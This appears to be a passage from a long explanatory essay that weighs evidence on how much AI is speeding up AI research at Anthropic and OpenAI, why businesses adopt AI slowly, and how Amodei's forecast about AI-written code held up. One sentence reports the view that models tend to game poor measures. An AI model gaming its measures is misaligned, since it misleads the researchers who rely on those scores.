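Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. His colleagues at METR use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Coding with AI may also be fun enough that people do too much of it. A commenter on Kwa's post wrote that AI makes it easier to test product ideas, but that people find good ones about as often as before.

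AI code may also be wordier. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise in Anthropic's output per person by 1.83 leaves about 4.4, and the square root of that is 2.1. Kwa prefers a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, which gives 1.8 to 2.1. The evidence on wordiness comes from only ten developers using much older models. Kwa also points out that Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters. A switch from human to AI coding style can't explain much of that later rise.

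The assumption about coding time matters more than the one about substitution. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the basic formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and at 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. He also assumes that AI doesn't help with other work, which is surely too pessimistic. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

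Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The basic formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they later use.

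### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments, which compete for scarce chips. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Allowing for wordier code lowers the uplift to 2, which makes research only 1.5 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

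When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it put AI's contribution "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. That is compatible with the estimated speed-up of 1.8, because the statement came at the start of the quarter that Kwa analysed. With the previous quarter's 5.8-fold rise in code, the same calculation gives 1.6, and less after any correction for wordiness.

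Anthropic's estimate has since gone up. In its public risk report that August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), in the private version the company put its central estimate just below twofold and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates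 Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

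A new way of training models to reason is a simpler explanation for much of the speed-up. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The new training caused that jump. Anthropic's models had no such jump in 2024 but had one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration it found on three of four measures to reasoning models. This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's speed-up well, but it is less helpful in explaining why progress was still fast a year later, and METR's answer to that question is redacted.

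If AI caused most of the doubling, it must be helping researchers far more than Kwa estimated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that progress comes partly from larger training runs, so AI can double the total only by making algorithms improve two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, so she squares those numbers to get an uplift of four to nine times. She then raises it to about ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times.

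Under Cotra's square-root rule, Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 means that algorithms improve only 1.6 times as fast, which is too little to double overall progress. Kwa's figure covers only coding and dates from the spring, so it could still be consistent with a doubling if AI's help has since grown quickly or extends well beyond code. If neither is true, AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR believes.

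### OpenAI's falling pretraining loss

Another sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

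In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. One would expect such an acceleration if AI had started making large contributions to pretraining research.

One would also expect this if OpenAI had fixed an old problem. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of human ideas, then used computing power it already had to train several larger models in quick succession. A backlog runs out, so the two explanations predict different things for 2027.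 If loss is still falling this fast after another year, gw's account will be much harder to defend.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Loss may now be shifting without a matching shift in capability. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that a METR research note from December 5 tries to explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two broader capability indexes did not. Until that discrepancy is explained, the loss figures are weak evidence that AI research as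 a whole has sped up twofold, let alone sevenfold.

### Tests of research itself

Code output and benchmark scores measure research ability only indirectly, and AI has done less well on more direct tests. In a test from July 2026, AI agents handled the engineering in AI research but struggled with other essential parts. A second model, run with different supporting software, failed in the same ways.

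Engineering skill may still be enough to advance AI research considerably. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Its models are very good at some of this. Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up when told to make code that trains a small model run faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, since the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

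The ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest an alternative. A separate Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The models are useful for catching mistakes, and their judgement is improving, but a company that let them choose every step would often do worse than one that relied on its researchers.

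OpenAI's internal results are similarly uneven. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% reliability, the *AI 2027* scenario projected task lengths 111 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 114 times what Google found.

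Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looks at METR's estimate of a doubling and puts Anthropic several months ahead of *AI 2027*. He and Naam can both be right, because Naam compares how long AI can work alone on messy real tasks, while Mowshowitz compares how fast research is going with people in charge. A researcher who directs several agents and corrects them often can get a lot done even if none of the agents could finish a two-day project alone. *AI 2027* may have been too optimistic about how independently AI would work and too pessimistic about how much a company could gain without that independence. The scenario's later stages, in which AI does the research and people can barely follow, still depend on AI working independently.

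### Whether the gains build on each other

A one-off doubling of research speed would bring forward the dates of future AI abilities but otherwise change the forecast little. The scenario in *AI 2027* depends on each gain making the next one come sooner. Suppose the next big improvement in AI takes 12 months, and each improvement makes research three times as fast but the next improvement twice as hard. The second would then take 8 months and the third 5.3. If this pattern continued, an unlimited number of improvements would fit into three years, though shortages of chips or electricity would break the pattern well before then. If each improvement instead made research only twice as fast and the next improvement three times as hard, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow even as AI helped more.

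Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Cotra stresses that discoveries get harder as they pile up, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the current pace. She thinks it is growing fast enough that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. OpenAI is more cautious and expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in its code and experiments. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

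A year of data from one company cannot settle this. Progress at Anthropic sped up, but so far a one-time increase to a faster constant rate would look much the same as the start of a runaway process. Kwa's simpler timelines model from February 2026, listed in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. It predates most of the evidence of a doubling, but it shows how much forecasts within one organisation can differ.

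### Large effects without wide adoption

AI can affect the world before most people use it. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in its first weeks. This one model changed the work of security teams even though few people had access to it. Slower human work can still hold back the benefits, as it did here when fixing flaws became the bottleneck. An attacker doesn't have to wait for the fixes, so the harmful effects of a sudden jump in ability could arrive sooner than the useful ones. The risk that people lose control of a powerful system likewise depends on what the system can do inside the company that built it, and very little on how many firms have bought it.

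The internal-use argument is much stronger about when AI will gain new abilities than about when the economy will change. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI transforms the economy by directing a rapid build-up of robots. Anthropic expects AI to speed up its own development, but is less sure that economic transformation would follow so quickly. It says that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change industrial production or the way societies are organised, since no amount of intelligence can show what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view on this point.

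AI companies also depend on adoption elsewhere, because sales to other firms and investors' hopes of future sales fund the growth in their computing power. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year. By Greenblatt's formula, that multiplies research speed by about 1.6 annually, even if AI gives researchers no further help. If customers adopted AI so slowly that the funding ran out, research inside the AI companies would slow down too.

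## The case that slow adoption reveals missing abilities

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly blame slow adoption on the time people and institutions take to change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this explanation is often an excuse. He thinks that if an AI could really replace a worker, firms would take it on faster than they hire people, so weak uptake is a sign that the models can't yet do the job.

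### Why a real substitute should spread quickly

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that large companies were slow to adopt AI because the models lacked abilities, not because managers were "too stodgy". He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, even though the tasks involve only text. It bothered him more that the models didn't improve with practice. His human editors learn what he and his audience like and get better over months, whereas a model may pick up his preferences during a session but loses them when it ends. He compares writing ever longer instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong.

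AI researchers call the missing ability continual learning. One reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, objects that its author only has to work out once how to make AI do a task. That is a fair answer for work that repeats. Patel later gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have some other small problem next week. Patel argues that employers value people because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. Brookings treats the cost of fitting AI to specialised work as an obstacle to diffusion, while Patel sees it as evidence of a missing ability.

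Patel (2025) was blunter in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writing of the diffusion explanation, "I think this is cope." He argues that an AI with human-like abilities could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Hiring people is risky because employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a firm that had vetted one AI model could run as many copies as it liked. Patel also quotes Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled immigrants manage to fit into an economy immediately.

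A surgeon trained abroad may have all the necessary skills and still spend years requalifying. Firms also have contracts, references and employment law for dealing with people, but much less experience of giving an AI agent access to customer records. Even an AI that could perfectly substitute for human workers would be adopted with some delay, though most firms seem unlikely to wait decades, given the savings.

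Patel's other evidence is that AI companies earn far less than knowledge workers, who are paid tens of trillions of dollars a year. He put the gap at four orders of magnitude, but it was probably closer to three, since Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and $20 trillion is 2,000 times that. Revenue also depends on price. If AI did $20 trillion worth of work for a hundredth of the wage, its makers would earn only $200 billion. So the gap shows that AI was replacing a small part of human work, but that part was larger than the revenue alone suggests.

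### Amodei's reply

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei described change as "extremely fast, but not instant". He said that any developer can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, yet individual developers and young start-ups adopt such tools many months before a large food company does.

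At the large company, lawyers have to approve the tool, security and compliance teams have to check it, and someone has to arrange access for everyone. Leaders who don't follow AI closely must decide it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Old software can also slow adoption. AI may be able to rewrite it, but somebody has to notice the problem and ask it to.

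The start-up and the food company can buy the same tool, so a general lack of ability can't explain why the food company adopts it months later. But Amodei gave no measurements of that delay, and his company sells the tool. His figures were for Anthropic's revenue, which grew about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Growth that fast is evidence against a lag of several decades, but it doesn't show what kept revenue from growing faster.

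Amodei and Patel disagree less than the word "cope" suggests. Amodei doesn't believe that faster adoption of existing models would be enough to transform the economy. He said that everyone in Washington would know if AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed. He also said that models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer through its screen, and that this missing ability was blocking deployment. Patel accepted that diffusion could cause a slight slowdown.

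Amodei and Patel disagree mainly about learning on the job. Amodei pointed out that users of coding agents rarely complain that the agent hasn't worked at the company for a year. It reads the existing code and quickly picks up what a new engineer might need six months to learn. Patel replied that coding is unusual because so much of what a worker needs to know is written down in the code. If he is right, coding agents spread early because software was the field where they could most easily do without continual learning. Amodei's emphasis was different on the podcast Cheeky Pint, where he granted that models are good at coding but called the speed of coding's growth "a statement about societal diffusion".

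In the February interview, Amodei thought that continual learning had a good chance of arriving within one or two years, and that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. Two months earlier, Patel had written that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

Amodei has also planned his company's spending around a lag. He expected AI as capable as his "country of geniuses" within one to three years, but thought trillions in revenue could take another year or two, perhaps even five. Anthropic has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead. He said it would go bankrupt if it bought computing power on the assumption of $1 trillion in annual revenue and got $800 billion. So it bought less than its forecasts of AI's abilities alone would have justified.

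### What depends on the answer

Suppose someone forecast in 2024 that AI would be able to do most of a company's accounting by 2026, but hardly any companies now use it that way. If approvals and old software are the reason, the forecast may have been right about AI's ability, and only the effects are late. But if the reason is that AI can't learn how each company keeps its books, the forecast was too early, and the low use isn't an adoption lag.

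The two explanations also lead to different predictions about what would happen if AI progress stopped. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on Patel's podcast in 2025 that people should still expect AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years, because firms could collect data on each task. Patel thought less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

A low adoption rate can't show whether AI lacks the necessary abilities, because a firm may decline to use AI either when AI's work is worth too little or when putting it in place costs too much. Better evidence comes from cases where the value changes and the cost mostly doesn't, or the reverse. A new model can make AI more valuable overnight while a firm's approval process stays the same. Adopting AI can cost less in a new project than in an established one, because the new project has fewer habits and less old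 software to change, even though both can use the same models. Researchers can also ask non-users why they don't use AI.

None of these tests fully separates missing abilities from organisational costs, because a missing ability can itself raise those costs. An AI that learned like a new employee, for example, would also be cheaper to install.

### Whether use jumps when models improve

AI use has grown quickly inside AI companies, where staff already have the tools and good reason to use them. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, collects figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The top tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers used about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 and over $7,000 worth by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude led under 1% of AI research and development work in February and over 26% in August, by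 the company's own measure.

Spending can rise because a model costs more to run, and people take time to learn how to direct several agents at once. But legal review can't easily explain the low figure Amodei gave in the February interview. He estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. METR's later findings imply a much larger effect by October. The simplest explanation for the small early effect is that the earlier models weren't good enough.

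Open-source projects show a similar jump. Robbes and colleagues found that the number adopting coding agents rose sharply in early 2026, shortly after Anthropic's models began improving faster, and that Claude Code was the most popular agent. The rise was steeper among new projects, but it also occurred among old ones, whose maintainers had not suddenly become more open to change. Part of the rise could be due to maintainers copying one another, or to agents leaving more visible traces.

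Ordinary businesses have responded more gradually, even though coding agents improved enormously from mid-2024 to late 2025. Over that period, the share of US businesses using AI to produce goods or services doubled to about 10%. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, describes this growth as steady.

A steady rise in adoption is consistent with organisational delay, but it would also occur if each firm needed a different level of ability before AI was worth buying. Most businesses don't write software, so a better coding agent changes little for them. The evidence for missing abilities is therefore strongest inside AI companies, where the organisational obstacles Amodei describes matter least. That evidence can't show how much those obstacles matter elsewhere.

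### New projects and old ones

New projects adopt agents much more often than old ones. In June 2026, Robbes and colleagues compared about 12,800 GitHub projects started after late August 2025 with about 127,700 older ones. They searched for files that configure or guide agents, and for commits that name an agent as author or co-author.

| Measure | Newer projects | Older projects |
|---|---|---|
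| Projects with signs of agent use, conservative count | 72% | 26% |
| Projects with signs of agent use, high estimate | 76% | 33% |
| Median AI-assisted share of commits | about 30% | about 10% |
| Median lines added in commits classed as human | 29 | 10 |

The last row suggests that the gap in intensity is larger than it appears. People are unlikely to have started making commits nearly three times as large, so many of the "human" commits in newer projects probably came from agents whose users had switched off the signature.

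If established habits and old code slow adoption, new projects should adopt AI faster, much as industries that were building new plants switched to electricity sooner. People starting projects can also choose tools that suit agents. Rust, a programming language whose strict automatic checks give agents useful feedback, appears in 10.5% of the newer projects that use agents and 5.3% of the older ones. Java, a longer-established language, appears in 0.7% of the newer projects and 3.1% of the older ones.

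Most of the newer projects are about as large as the older ones, and larger projects generally adopt more in both groups, so code size is not an obvious alternative explanation.

A bigger problem is that the new projects' topic labels are overwhelmingly about AI, especially agents and add-ons for particular coding agents. Someone building an add-on for Claude Code will probably use Claude Code, however old the project is. The comparison is therefore partly between AI enthusiasts and everyone else, and it can't show how quickly a new accounting program would adopt agents compared with an old one. Comparing new and old projects on the same topic would be fairer.

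The sample's selection criteria may widen the gap further. A project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, thresholds that are easier to reach in a few months with an agent. Suppose people start 1,000 projects, half of them with agents. If 40% of the agent projects and 15% of the others grow large enough in time, the sample will contain 200 projects with agents and 75 without. Agents would then appear in 73% of the sample, though only half of all new projects used them.

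The data show signs of this. Within the newer group, 72% of the youngest projects had agent files, compared with 44% of those about six months old. Six months is too short for much organisational inertia to build up. Either the youngest projects needed agents to qualify so quickly, or people who started later had better agents to choose from.

Comparing projects within large organisations removes some of these differences. At Microsoft, 63% of 52 new projects had agent files, compared with 31% of 934 old ones. Summed across the seven organisations that Robbes and colleagues list, the figures are 76 of 122 new projects (62%) and 495 of 2,276 old ones (22%). Projects at the same company presumably face similar legal and security rules, so company-wide approval can't easily explain the gap.

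The remaining explanation is the projects themselves. Some old ones may need so few changes that nobody bothers to set up an agent. Others may depend on knowledge that their maintainers have never written down. *Agentic Much?* cites a study by Kumar and colleagues, who watched 19 developers work with the coding tool Cursor. The main barrier was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge, and the agent did better when developers supplied it.

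This fits Patel's view as well as Amodei's. Older projects have more unwritten knowledge, which current agents can't pick up because they don't learn on the job. Maintainers compensate by writing and revising guidance files for agents. Among projects with these files, 35% of the newer ones had changed them more than 20 times, compared with 15% of the older ones. The files resemble the written instructions in Patel's saxophone lesson, except that in software they seem to work well enough for people to keep writing them.

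So the gap is decent evidence that starting afresh makes adoption easier, but weak evidence about why. Comparisons between industries are also weak evidence about why adoption differs. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds very aggressive adoption among large technology companies and slow but accelerating adoption among other large companies. All of these companies can buy the same models, but technology companies also have more of the work that AI does best.

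### The reasons non-users give

US businesses that don't plan to use AI most often say that it doesn't apply to what they do. Garcia Luna reports that roughly 20% have safety concerns and a similar share don't know what AI can do.

There is also little sign that many willing firms are waiting for approval. In the Census survey that Bonney and colleagues analysed, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months was only four percentage points higher than the share already using it. If legal and security reviews were holding up a large share of firms, that gap should be wider. The survey counts firms equally, though, so the gap is weak evidence about the large companies Amodei had in mind. It also counts a company as an adopter if its marketing team uses a chatbot, even while its lawyers spend a year reviewing a coding agent.

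*AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) asked 359 designers who used AI and 84 who didn't about barriers to using it. The only barrier that non-users reported significantly more often than users was that AI didn't seem useful (40.5% against 16.4%). The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they reported organisational constraints, but with only 84 non-users the survey could have missed a modest difference.

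*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) reports why 38 non-users had not adopted the tools. About 23% lacked the skills or time, 21% saw no need, and 19% thought the tools weren't good enough. Security concerns accounted for 13% and rules for 10%. The sample is so small that any of these figures could be off by ten points or more. Still, they suggest that no single cause dominates, even in the occupation where AI has spread fastest.

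Taken at face value, these answers support Patel, because non-users say more often that AI isn't useful to them than that someone has forbidden it. But non-users also have the least experience of what AI can do. A factory owner in 1900 with a working steam engine might have said that electric motors didn't apply to his business, and he would have been right about his factory as it was. "Doesn't apply" can mean that AI lacks an ability, that the firm has no suitable work, or that nobody there has thought of a use yet. Asking the same firms again after they had tried a current model for a month would help to distinguish these explanations.

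### An ability AI research may not need

For most of this dispute, Patel argued that missing abilities meant longer timelines. In November 2026 he shortened his timeline, though he still thought those abilities were missing. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come as early as 2027.

His reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has excelled at. Researchers can try huge numbers of ideas and quickly measure whether a model has improved, without needing a deep theory of why. This reverses part of his argument from December 2025, when he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability.

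Patel (2026) still thinks weak learning makes AI less useful at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He now thinks slow uptake in offices reveals a real gap in ability, but that AI research can advance without first closing it. Slow uptake should then push back forecasts of when AI will be able to do general office work, and have much less effect on forecasts of automated AI research.

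One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that deciding what to measure is most of the work of building general AI, and that models tend to game poor measures. Patel replies that researchers have plenty of good measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. That comes close to measuring the ability he says AI lacks. If AI's scores in mathematics and coding kept climbing while its speed at learning new games hardly changed, he would have good reason to return to his longer timeline.

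## Has AI taken over coding as fast as forecast?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still decide what the software should do and how to design it. The first deadline fell between June and September 2025, and the second in March 2026.

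Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all the code anyone writes, which is the plainest reading. Fore's article quoted the "may" about the second deadline, but a photo caption left it out. That same week, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed and said the share would be more like 20 to 30%.

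Amodei's forecast was wrong by a wide margin if he meant all code. It was still wrong on the usual measure if he meant only Anthropic's code, though Anthropic came close to 90% some months later. Krishna's figure was too low.

### AI's share before the forecast

The best measurement from before the forecast is in *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti et al., *Science*, 2026). The paper estimates that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that US developers contributed to open-source projects on GitHub at the end of 2024.

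Since people may under-report their use of AI at work, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code by its style. Their human examples were mostly functions from 2018, before AI could write usable code. To make matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Given one human function and one AI function, the classifier rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. The researchers applied it to 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers.

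AI's share of code was 23 to 24% in Germany and France and 20% in India, with Russia and China further behind. Developers new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers over time and found that a rise in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Experienced developers accounted for all of that gain. Their commits rose 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no significant change. If the extra commits are as valuable as the others, they are worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the United States. The researchers think errors in measuring AI use make their estimates of its effects too low.

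The classifier was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots, and the study covers only open-source Python. But the 29% is close to what Microsoft and Amazon claimed for their own code, and Google's share was already above 25% when Amodei spoke. Krishna's 20 to 30% was therefore roughly the level AI had already reached, while Amodei forecast that this share would triple within six months.

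### Anthropic's own code

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the forecast in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after Amodei made it. It charitably assumed he meant Anthropic's code, and estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. The estimate is informed guesswork based on public statements and private conversations with staff.

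The result depends on which code is counted. Engineers also write scripts that they run once and throw away, and AI wrote a larger share of those. Redwood Research thinks the AI share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code is counted. But most people who hear "90% of the code" would not think of throwaway scripts.

That autumn, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Several news articles reported only the first statement.

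Redwood Research takes Amodei's "three to six months" to mean a median of about four and a half months, which implies a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six. On that reading, Amodei gave the actual outcome about a one-in-three chance. Redwood Research's author, who had expected the forecast to fail, claims a little over one "bit" of credit against him, meaning that the author would have given that outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. One miss of this size is only mild evidence that a forecaster is overconfident. The author is more worried that Amodei did not plainly admit the miss.

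In May 2026, 14 months after the forecast, Anthropic put Claude's share of merged lines of code at over 80%. The company calls this measure conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps and the remaining lines include files generated by ordinary software. If Claude's share was exactly 80% and half of the other 20% was auto-generated, Claude would have written 80 of every 90 lines composed by either a person or Claude, or 89%. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those figures include scripts and experimental code.

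The narrow forecast was therefore close to true by May 2026, about eight months after the latest date it gave. Redwood Research's guess that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months in total looks about right.

In the same series, Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. That is far below the 29% for US open-source Python two months earlier. Anthropic's staff may have used AI far less than ordinary programmers did, but more likely the company's system missed code that engineers copied from a chatbot into their editors, which Anthropic describes as normal practice at the time. The rise from almost nothing to over 80% therefore probably overstates the change.

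Slow adoption can't explain much of the gap between forecast and reality at Anthropic, because its staff can use new models before the public does. If Claude was writing only half of their merged code in autumn 2025, it probably couldn't yet write most of the other half well enough.

### Google and the wider profession

AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% in autumn 2025, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Engineers had to approve the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports these figures along with a survey by Sonar, which makes code-checking tools. Sonar's respondents, all of whom had used AI at work, estimated that AI generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

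The broadest survey of how much code AI writes is JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). JetBrains, which sells programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers around the world how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. On average, they said agents had fully generated about 47% of it.

The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow instead measures how many people use agents. Its *Agents on a leash* reports that daily use at work rose from 14% of respondents in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

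| Date | Whose work | What counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | US developers on GitHub | Open-source Python functions that a classifier labels AI-generated | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| 2025 | 979 technology professionals who use AI | Code AI generated or significantly assisted, by their own estimate | 42% | EconoTimes |
| Autumn 2025 | Google | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 50% | EconoTimes |
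| Autumn 2025 | Anthropic | Merged lines that AI wrote, by an outside estimate | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| April 2026 | Google | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | 75% | EconoTimes |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Merged lines that the company can attribute to Claude | over 80% | Anthropic |
| May–July 2026 | Professional developers worldwide | Work code that agents fully generated, by their own estimate | 47% | JetBrains |
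| 2025 | Stack Overflow's annual survey | People who use agents at work daily | 14% | Stack Overflow |
| April 2026 | Stack Overflow's short survey | People who use agents at work daily | 37% | Stack Overflow |

None of the code shares reached 90%, even a year after the start of Amodei's first deadline window. They also can't be averaged into a single figure for the industry, because "significantly assisted" is a much looser standard than "fully generated" and Google's engineers are not a representative sample of the world's programmers.

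### What the 47% leaves out

The JetBrains respondents also said that they wrote about 38% of their code with some AI assistance and 27% entirely by hand. With the 47% generated by agents, that adds up to 112%. The total exceeds 100% mainly because respondents chose from ranges such as 1–20%, and JetBrains used the midpoint of each range. A developer whose code was 98% agent-generated, 1% assisted and 1% manual would count as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111% in total. Scaled to total 100%, the averages are 42% for agents, 34% for assisted code and 24% for manual code. Even if all AI-assisted code counted as AI-written, the AI-written share would be about 76%.

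The average also gives every developer equal weight, however much code they produce. JetBrains sorts respondents into three groups. On average, agents generate 84% of the code for agentic coders (31% of the sample), 40% for AI-assisted coders (47% of the sample), and about 10% for manual coders (23% of the sample). Weighted by group size, these shares average 47%. If each agentic coder produces three times as much code as each of the other developers, agents' share of all the code rises to 61%. No weighting of the three groups could bring it to 90%, because even the agentic coders average only 84%.

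For some developers, Amodei's forecast has more or less come true. About 22% of the developers JetBrains surveyed said agents generated over 80% of their code, as did 42% of those whose main tool is OpenAI's Codex. Developers who work mainly in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, languages common in web software, said agents generated 54 to 55% of their code on average. Those who work in C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand.

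Two patterns from 2024 have reversed. Beginners used AI for more of their code then, but in the JetBrains survey senior developers more often handed nearly everything to agents. This would make sense if directing an agent and checking its work take more experience than accepting a suggested line. China lagged in the *Science* study, but 32 to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea now have agents generate over 80% of their code, about twice the rate in Europe. China may have caught up in 18 months, or GitHub data may represent China poorly because many programmers there use a local alternative, Gitee.

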